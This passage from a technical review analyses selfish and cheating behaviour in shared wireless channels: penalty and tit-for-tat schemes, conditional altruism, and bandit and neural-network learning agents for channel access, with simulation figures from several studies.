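The penalty destroys the excess throughput instead of sharing it out. In the ALOHA example, total throughput is 44% lower while the sender remains aggressive. In Čagalj and colleagues' simulations of ten cheaters and ten obedient stations, the results depend heavily on whether penalised cheaters react. Either one or three of the cheaters started with a window below 30, the best common window for the cheaters. The figures are in bytes per second for each station.

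| Cheaters that start below 30 | Those cheaters | Other cheaters | Obedient stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which ignores the penalty | 7,650 | 7,826 | 1,286 |
| One, which lengthens its window | 11,577 | 11,448 | 2,318 |
| Three, which ignore the penalty | 2,565–2,843 | 2,544 | 270 |
| Three, which lengthen their windows | 10,185–10,356 | 10,172 | 1,981 |

Three stubborn cheaters reduce the other cheaters' throughput by three quarters and the obedient stations' throughput by even more. The scheme deters a station that responds to incentives, but it can badly damage the network's performance when a station is faulty or malicious. It also does little for obedient stations, which get about a fifth of a cheater's throughput even when the scheme works.

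The penalty can make almost any common window an equilibrium, so the stations still have to find the best one. In Čagalj and colleagues' method, the stations start with small windows. One station lengthens its window by a step and penalises the others until they match it. The stations repeat this until a step no longer raises throughput by at least 10%. The station that moves first loses throughput until the rest follow. Čagalj and colleagues accept this because their game never ends, but a user who will soon leave has less reason to go first.

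In an earlier scheme by Kyasanur and Vaidya, which Čagalj and colleagues summarise, the receiver assigns each sender its waiting time and gives longer waits to a sender that starts too soon. This avoids deliberate interference, but it requires changing the protocol, and a sender and receiver can collude to evade it.

### False alarms and mistaken identity

Wi-Fi divides the channel unevenly over short periods, so an honest station can look like a cheat. Čagalj and colleagues tested detection with 30 stations, 29 of which used a contention window of 30. When the remaining station also used 30, it still delivered 6% more than the station it was compared with, enough to fail a test with a 5% margin. Short tests are unreliable probably because each station delivers so few packets. The Wi-Fi throughput formula gives only about 11 per station in five seconds on this channel, so one extra packet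 is a 9% difference.

A margin above 10%, or at least 15 seconds of measurement, reduces false alarms but lets mild cheating through. Windows of 20 or less were easy to detect, but by the odds formula a station with a window of 26 delivers only 16% more than stations at 30, so it usually passes a test with a 20% margin. If stations lengthen their windows after brief penalties, false alarms can also push the whole network towards windows that are too long.

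Čagalj and colleagues argue that a cheat gains nothing by punishing honest stations. If it drives the others to longer contention windows, its throughput becomes noticeably higher than theirs, and they penalise it until it lengthens its window too. All the stations then end up with windows that are too long.

The comparison also depends on several conditions:

- **Fixed identities.** Čagalj and colleagues assume that every station has an authentic address. A station that could divide its packets between two addresses would seem to deliver half as much from each, and could take two shares without failing the test.
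- **No hidden senders.** All the stations have to hear one another. A station between two groups that can't hear each other competes with both and gets an unfairly small share in each, so it may accuse honest neighbours.
- **Equal traffic.** Longer packets also raise a station's throughput, so Čagalj and colleagues suggest comparing waiting times instead when packets differ or some senders are hidden.

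### A low success rate as a warning

A sender can check for selfish behaviour by counting how many of its own transmissions succeed, without identifying any other sender. Ma and colleagues derived such a test for their cooperative senders with memory. They calculate that if each sender holds the channel for an average of eight slots, at least 42 out of 43 transmissions should succeed, however many senders there are. A lower success rate would indicate a selfish node.

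This threshold is too strict for the paper's own model. Each run of successes ends in a collision between at least two senders, so at least two transmissions fail for every eight that succeed. The success rate of honest senders therefore can't exceed 80%, and with ten senders it is about 78%. If they applied the 42/43 rule, they would detect a selfish node where there was none. An outsider that transmits in a tenth of the slots lowers their success rate only to about 71%, so even with a corrected threshold they would need many transmissions to be sure it was there.

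Once the honest senders suspect a selfish node, they retry more often, until even a node that transmits in every slot delivers less than its fair share. With ten senders, the nine honest ones have to raise their retry probability from 0.015 to about 0.283, which cuts the selfish node's throughput from 0.875 packets per slot to 0.05. The honest senders still deliver nothing while the selfish node keeps transmitting, and they use much more energy.

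A false alarm also does harm. If all ten senders are honest but switch to the higher retry probability, their total throughput falls from 0.508 to 0.13 packets per slot.

### Copying the most aggressive station

Under tit-for-tat, stations respond to aggression by becoming equally aggressive, so they don't need to interfere deliberately. Earlier work on the strategy dealt only with contention windows, but a Wi-Fi station can also take more of the channel by sending slowly, so that each packet lasts longer. *Joint Rate Adaptation and Medium Access in Wireless LANs* (Chen and Vasilakos, 2012) extended the strategy to both, with each station matching the smallest contention window and the longest packet duration it observes.

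Since every packet then takes the same time, a station no longer gains time on the channel by sending slowly. It still tends to choose a data rate slightly below the best one for the network, because a packet sent at a lower rate is less likely to fail, and a failure doubles the station's window. In simulations with 12 identical stations, selfish stations chose a window of 220, while the best window for the network was 265. In networks where link quality varied at random, the best possible throughput averaged at most 1.12 times the equilibrium throughput and never exceeded 1.25 times.

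These figures are for the best equilibrium. Tit-for-tat has others, including a collapse in which no station waits. Stations with different preferences can also drive one another down. Chen and Vasilakos give a hypothetical example of two stations whose throughput depends on their common window.

| Common window | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.165 |
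| 4 | 0.16 | 0.163 |
| 5 | Below 0.16 | 0.166 |

If both stations start with a window of 5, station 1 gains by cutting its window to 4, and station 2 copies it. Station 2 then gains by cutting to 3, and station 1 by cutting to 2. Neither gains by going lower, but both did better at 4, and tit-for-tat can't get them back there.

To find the best equilibrium, Chen and Vasilakos have one station coordinate a search. This station signals the others to lengthen their windows one step at a time, and each station records which windows it would willingly keep. The search requires some cooperation, but Chen and Vasilakos argue that selfish stations have reason to take part because they benefit from the result.

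Small errors matter less under tit-for-tat than in a penalty scheme. With 12 stations, any common window from 100 to 500 gave at least 85% of the best throughput. But tit-for-tat can't target an individual cheat, as a penalty can.

### Restraint that depends on what others do

People often cooperate when they see others doing so. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* builds this into a sender's payoff, and Antoniadis, Fdida and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed medium access control with conditionally altruistic users*, develop the same model further. After dividing by the energy cost per attempt, the payoff is

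c log Tᵢ + aA·T̄ − qᵢ.

Here Tᵢ is the sender's own throughput, T̄ is the average throughput of the others, and c and a are weights. A is the probability that all the others are silent. It makes the altruism conditional, because a sender gives the others' throughput more weight when they leave the channel free more often. With fixed altruism, the formula omits A.

A selfish sender has a = 0 and transmits with probability c. Antoniadis and colleagues compared this case with others for c = 0.5, setting a to 20 for the altruists. The table gives packets per slot for each sender.

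| Behaviour | 4 senders | 8 senders |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed altruism | 0.0935 | 0.0277 |
| Conditional altruism | 0.1044 | 0.0039 |
| Cooperation by rule | 0.0972 | 0.0478 |

With four senders, conditional altruism gives the highest throughput, even higher than the cooperative rule, which is also designed to save energy. With eight senders it has no effect, because when the other seven each transmit half the time, they are all silent in less than 1% of slots, and a sender therefore puts almost no weight on their throughput. The sender mistakes a large number of competitors for selfish ones and stops holding back when restraint is most needed.

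Low demand causes the opposite mistake, since a sender can't tell a neighbour with nothing to send from one that is holding back. Too much altruism also wastes capacity. With five senders and a = 100, each transmits with probability 0.089, and together they deliver 0.31 packets per slot out of a possible 0.41. Antoniadis and colleagues propose to include the number of competing senders in a later version of the model.

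Conditional altruism doesn't protect senders from a less altruistic neighbour. When three senders all have an altruism weight of a = 50, each delivers 0.083 packets per slot. If one lowers its weight to 30, it delivers 0.13 and the others 0.074 each. The other two respond to how busy the whole channel is, so they don't withdraw their restraint from the sender that exploits it.

The senders' starting point also affects which equilibrium they reach. In a version where three senders pay for delivered packets instead of attempts, they can settle at an access probability of 0.1, where each delivers 0.081 packets per slot, or at 0.75, where each delivers 0.047. About 56% of starting points lead to the better equilibrium. This rises to 84% if one sender adjusts four times as fast as the others, and falls to 50% if it adjusts at a tenth of their speed.

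Antoniadis and colleagues suggest that software could let users mark their traffic as urgent or not, and encourage them to choose a lower priority when others are doing the same. Users could then take more of the channel when they really needed it, without paying for access. But a greedy user could mark everything as urgent, and Antoniadis and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

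## Agents that learn when to transmit

A device can also learn how often to transmit from its own successes and failures. In each slot, a learning sender transmits or waits, sees what happens and receives a reward, which is a number that the designer attaches to each outcome. It then revises its estimate Q of the average reward for the action it took. A common rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest reward r:

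new Q = Q + α(r − Q).

With α = 0.1, a collision that earns −1 lowers an estimate of 0.5 to 0.35. Computer scientists call such a learner a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler who can compare slot machines only by playing them. The learner has to keep trying actions that look worse, or it may never find out if one of them is better.

The simplest bandit theory assumes that each action has a fixed average reward. On a shared channel, the reward for transmitting depends on how often the others transmit, and they are learning too. If ten agents start by transmitting half the time, only one attempt in 512 succeeds, so they all learn to transmit less. Attempts then succeed more often, which makes transmitting worthwhile again.

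### Early learners with beliefs about their rivals

In 2009, Su and van der Schaar tried a different kind of learner in *Dynamic Conjectures in Random Access Networks Using Bio-inspired Learning*. Each sender measures A, the probability that all the others are silent, and assumes that A will fall by a times any increase in its own access probability q. The best choice under that belief is

new q = q/2 + A/(2a),

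up to a maximum of 1. The sender settles where q = A/a, so a larger a makes it more cautious.

Su and van der Schaar proved that senders return to such a resting point after a small disturbance if their access probabilities there add up to less than 1. Under this condition, at most one sender can have an access probability above 0.5. They conclude that a network can remain stable with a node that transmits nearly all the time if the others transmit rarely, but that too many aggressive nodes may bring a tragedy of the commons. A stable network can still share the channel unfairly. For example, one sender with an access probability of 0.9 and nine with 0.01 each meet the condition, but the first sender accounts for 99% of the packets delivered.

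The senders are guaranteed to settle from any starting point if, for each sender, the values of 1/a for all the others add up to less than 1. Ten senders with a = 10 meet this condition. They settle at q = 0.058 and deliver 0.339 packets per slot. To settle at q = 0.1, the best common value, they need a = 3.87, which is too low for the guarantee to apply.

Each sender holds back because it believes that the others will leave fewer free slots if it transmits more. But under this rule the others back off, so the belief is wrong. If one of the ten senders with a = 3.87 fixes its access probability at 0.5, the other nine lower theirs from 0.1 to 0.071. The aggressive sender then delivers 0.257 packets per slot, compared with 0.194 if the others had stayed at 0.1. A learner that tested its belief would find that transmitting more increases its throughput.

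### Bandits that share and bandits that monopolise

Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, gave their agents no such beliefs. Every agent always has a packet to send and receives a reward of 1 for a successful transmission, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. The agents start untrained, exchange no messages and don't know how many others there are. Each simulation lasted 30,000 slots, and Szczech and colleagues averaged throughput over the last tenth of each of five runs.

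Szczech and colleagues compared several ways for agents to choose actions based on experience. A Softmax agent keeps a preference for each action and converts the preferences into probabilities, so it never rules an action out. EXP3, an algorithm designed for rewards that may change arbitrarily, also chooses at random. A Thompson-sampling agent draws a plausible average reward for each action, given what it has seen, and takes the action with the higher draw. As it gathers evidence, the draws vary less and it settles on one action. They tested two versions of Thompson sampling, one of which gradually discounts old evidence.

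| Agents | Total throughput | How they share |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Close to 1/e in large networks | Nearly equal access probabilities |
| EXP3 | Close to 1/e in large networks | Nearly equal, with slightly more variation |
| Thompson sampling, old evidence discounted | About 0.92 with five senders, below 1/e in large networks | A few nearly always transmit, most almost never |
| Thompson sampling, no discounting | Close to 1 at every size | As few as one nearly always transmits |

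Szczech and colleagues named the Softmax version SALSA. Its Jain's fairness index stayed above 0.93, but they had tuned every algorithm for both throughput and fairness, using networks of five and 20 agents. An owner who cared only about one device would tune the algorithm differently.

They also compared SALSA with three existing methods, each with fixed settings. Exponential backoff with a window between 4 and 16 came close to the best throughput only with five or ten senders. In ALOHA-Q, each agent learns to claim one slot in a repeating cycle. A 20-slot cycle was full only when there were exactly 20 senders, since five senders, for example, can fill at most a quarter of it.

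The third method, MTOA-L, has two versions. In one, each sender transmits at random with a fixed probability. This version did about as well as SALSA when the probability was matched to the number of senders, and worse otherwise. The other version lets a successful sender hold the channel. With a low retry probability, it brought throughput close to 1 but reduced fairness. With 20 senders, SALSA reached a Jain's fairness index of 0.9 over about 450 slots, compared with 350 for the matched version without holding and 2,200 for the matched version with holding.

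### Do the agents find an equilibrium?

Szczech and colleagues compare their agents with the best common access probability, 1/N, rather than with the equilibria of the game their rewards create, which is the one-shot game with c = 1. For ten senders, the equilibrium in which all use the same access probability has a probability of 0.074 and a throughput of 0.371, while the best common value gives 0.1 and 0.387. With many senders, the throughputs are 0.347 and 0.368. A result "close to 1/e" therefore can't show whether the agents have found the optimum or only the equilibrium.

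A noisy channel distinguishes the two better. If noise destroys a share e of the packets sent alone, and the agents count each loss as a collision, transmitting breaks even when 2(1 − e)A = 1. With 20 senders and e = 0.2, the equilibrium throughput falls 32%, from 0.358 to 0.244. Szczech and colleagues report that SALSA's throughput falls in proportion to 1 − e, which would be a 20% drop. Either the agents do not settle at the equilibrium or they hadn't reached it when the runs ended.

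The Thompson-sampling agents, especially those that don't discount, end up close to the one-shot game's monopolies. This is less surprising given that the equal equilibrium is unstable when senders adjust gradually towards whatever gives a higher payoff. If one sender transmits slightly more than the others, the others have more collisions and cut back. The first sender then succeeds more often and transmits still more.

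SALSA's equal shares may be temporary. Its step size is 0.02 and its temperature, which controls how random the choices are, is 9.9. With these settings, under the usual Softmax update, a small difference between the odds of two of the ten senders would take about 34,000 slots to double, which is longer than the simulation. Longer runs would show whether the equal shares last.

### Taking penalties away

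If collisions carry no penalty, theory predicts that a selfish sender will always transmit, so the outcome is a monopoly or a collapse. Wojnar, Rusek and colleagues (2026), in *KISS*, came close to testing this prediction. Each of their agents uses a neural network that takes in information from the last ten slots, including what the agent did, what it heard and how long it has waited. The network adds random variation to its weights in each slot, so agents can randomise their choices.

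The agents get a reward of 1 for a delivered packet and −1 for a collision. A sender with a packet can wait about 25 slots without penalty. After that, the penalty for each further slot grows, up to 1. Wojnar and colleagues removed one kind of penalty at a time.

| Rewards | Total throughput | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| All penalties | About 0.35 to 0.4 | High at every size |
| No collision penalty | Near zero with 25 or more senders | Below 0.2 at every size |
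| No waiting penalty | About 0.85 with 35 senders | Below 0.1 with 30 or more |

The collapse without a collision penalty fits the prediction, but the test did not exactly match the game with c = 0, because agents still lost 1 when a packet reached its limit of eight retransmissions. If that happened at about one collision in eight, the average penalty per collision would be 1/8, and a large selfish population would still deliver 0.244 packets per slot. The waiting penalty probably explains the rest of the collapse, because agents lost more by staying silent than from most collisions.

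Without the waiting penalty, the rewards for senders with full queues are again close to those in the one-shot game with c = 1, and the agents moved towards a monopoly. With 35 senders, a Jain's index of 0.1 corresponds to three or four senders delivering equal amounts and the rest delivering nothing.

The waiting penalty makes a monopoly harder to sustain in a large network. A silent sender can avoid most of the penalty by transmitting about once every 25 slots, even if it collides. If 34 senders do this, another sender trying to monopolize the channel succeeds only a quarter of the time and does better to hold back. With 16 or fewer rivals, it would still gain by transmitting in every slot, so this effect doesn't explain why small networks also shared fairly. Memory seems to matter in small networks, since those with five and ten agents had higher throughput but were much less fair when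 agents saw only the latest slot.

With all the penalties in place, the agents' access probability followed 1/N closely, although they didn't know N. The one-shot equilibrium with c = 1 is lower, about 0.69/N in a large network, and a penalty for waiting raises the probability above it. The match with 1/N thus depends on how the designers balanced the two penalties. Throughput stayed near 0.4 as senders joined or left, apart from brief drops.

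One baseline was DLMA, a neural-network method from Yu, Wang and Liew's *Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2017). With up to 15 senders it had high throughput and low fairness, and with 20 or more its throughput fell to zero. Wojnar and colleagues think that in the smaller networks one agent kept transmitting while the others stayed silent to avoid collision penalties. But their summary of DLMA lists rewards of only 1 and 0, so there was no penalty to avoid. A more likely reason is that they used the version that aims to maximize total throughput, which a single agent can do by transmitting constantly.

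### Rewarding the whole network's success

In *Throughput-Optimal Random Access*, Zhao and Dai (2025) compared agents rewarded only for their own successes with agents rewarded for everyone's. Neither kind is penalized for collisions. Each agent chooses between transmitting and L identical ways of doing nothing. Its estimates for these L + 1 options all start at zero and it breaks ties at random, so at first it transmits with probability 1/(L + 1).

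In MTOA-L, only the successful sender gets a reward. Its estimate for transmitting rises above zero, so it transmits again in the next slot. Failures shrink the estimate, and the agent resets it to zero once it falls below a threshold. With α = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.05, an estimate near 1 falls to 0.1 after one failure and 0.01 after two, so the sender gives up the channel after failing twice with the same packet.

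If senders give up after one failure, their total throughput is at most N/(2N − 1), the same limit as for Ma and colleagues' cooperative senders with memory. If they persist through the first failure, an interruption usually wastes only one slot, because the newcomer goes back to its low retry probability. Total throughput can then approach 1, although the other senders may wait a long time.

In MTOA-G, every agent gets a reward of 1 when any agent succeeds. The silent agents therefore learn to stay silent, and the successful sender keeps transmitting without interruption until all the agents reset their estimates after M slots. Zhao and Dai compared the highest throughput the two schemes could reach while keeping Jain's index over ten million slots at or above 0.99.

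| Senders | Own successes (MTOA-L) | Everyone's successes (MTOA-G) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.747 | 0.983 |

Zhao and Dai credit the shared reward for the difference. The common reset also helps because it reserves the channel for the winner, which by their formulas holds it for about 1,000 slots in the smaller network and 100 in the larger.

An agent with a different reward could exploit this arrangement. If one of 100 MTOA-G agents ignored the others' successes and transmitted in every slot, it would find the others all silent within about three slots of each reset, on average, and then have the channel to itself until the next reset. It would deliver 0.998 packets per slot, about 100 times its fair share, while the others learned that staying silent is rewarded. Zhao and Dai consider only networks in which all agents use the same scheme.

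### Wi-Fi access points that keep adjusting

A learner has more to choose from in Wi-Fi. *Learning-Based Channel Access in Wi-Fi* (Casasnovas, Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) simulated access points that choose any of seven channel blocks, from 20 to 80 MHz wide, and a contention window between 16 and 1,024. The reward is higher the sooner a transmission finishes, and falls to zero at ten milliseconds. The access points don't double their windows after a collision.

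Three learning networks with constant traffic spread themselves over different parts of the band without communicating. With the best algorithm, which also accounts for how busy each channel is, their average throughput was over 20% higher than when all three followed the standard on the same 80 MHz channel. But learning did not always settle. In one simulation with two busy networks and two quieter ones, the busy networks kept reacting to each other, and whenever one improved the other got worse.

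Random experiments make this instability worse. A companion study, *Performance Evaluation of Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Wi-Fi Channel Access* (Casasnovas, Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025), tested an algorithm that occasionally picks a setting at random. Three learning networks kept moving between channel arrangements. They averaged 196 Mbit/s each when one agent chose all the settings of an access point, and 173 Mbit/s when three agents divided the choices. Standard networks get about 200 Mbit/s. Each of the three agents experimented 3.8% of the time, so at least one did so in about 11% of rounds, compared with 2% for the single agent. Each experiment can prompt the neighbours to move too.

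### Learners beside senders that never change

Yu and colleagues put one DLMA agent on a channel with a scheduled sender, which used three of every ten slots, and an ALOHA sender with a fixed access probability q. The agent came close to the best possible result for every q they tried, without being told how either sender worked.

In the slots that the scheduled sender leaves free, total throughput is highest if the agent always transmits when the ALOHA sender's transmission probability, q, is below 0.5 and never transmits when q is above 0.5. An agent that learns this policy shuts out an ALOHA sender below the threshold and gives way completely to one above it. Rewarding the agent only for its own results, with 1 for a success, 0 for staying silent and −1 for a collision, leads to the same threshold, because transmitting then has an expected payoff of 1 − 2q. Without the penalty for collisions,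 the agent would transmit however aggressive the other sender was.

The modest senders did no better when there were several learners. Yu and colleagues combined three DLMA agents with two ALOHA senders at q = 0.1 and a scheduled sender that used two slots in ten. One agent could take every slot the schedule left free, so the other two agents and both ALOHA senders delivered nothing.

Casasnovas and colleagues' first study includes a similar Wi-Fi test, in which two networks learned while two others followed the standard on a fixed 80 MHz channel. The figures are combined throughputs in Mbit/s.

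| | First two networks | Other two networks | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the standard | 304 | 303 | 607 |
| First two learn | 398 | 124 | 522 |

The learners gained about 30%, the standard networks lost 59% and the total fell by 14%. Much of the damage came from the learners' choice of channel. They moved to narrower blocks, while each standard network could transmit only when the whole 80 MHz was idle. When a single learner had an empty channel available, it moved there, and its neighbours lost nothing even though it mostly used the smallest contention window.

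The standard networks in that test were rigid rather than aggressive. Szczech and colleagues leave coexistence with other kinds of sender for later work, but their rewards allow a prediction. Suppose nine agents like theirs share a channel with one sender that always transmits with probability q = 0.3. At the equilibrium where the agents all transmit with the same probability, that probability is 0.041. Together they deliver 0.185 packets per slot, while the fixed sender delivers 0.205. If the fixed sender transmits more than half the time, no agent can expect to gain from transmitting, and all nine should learn to stay silent.
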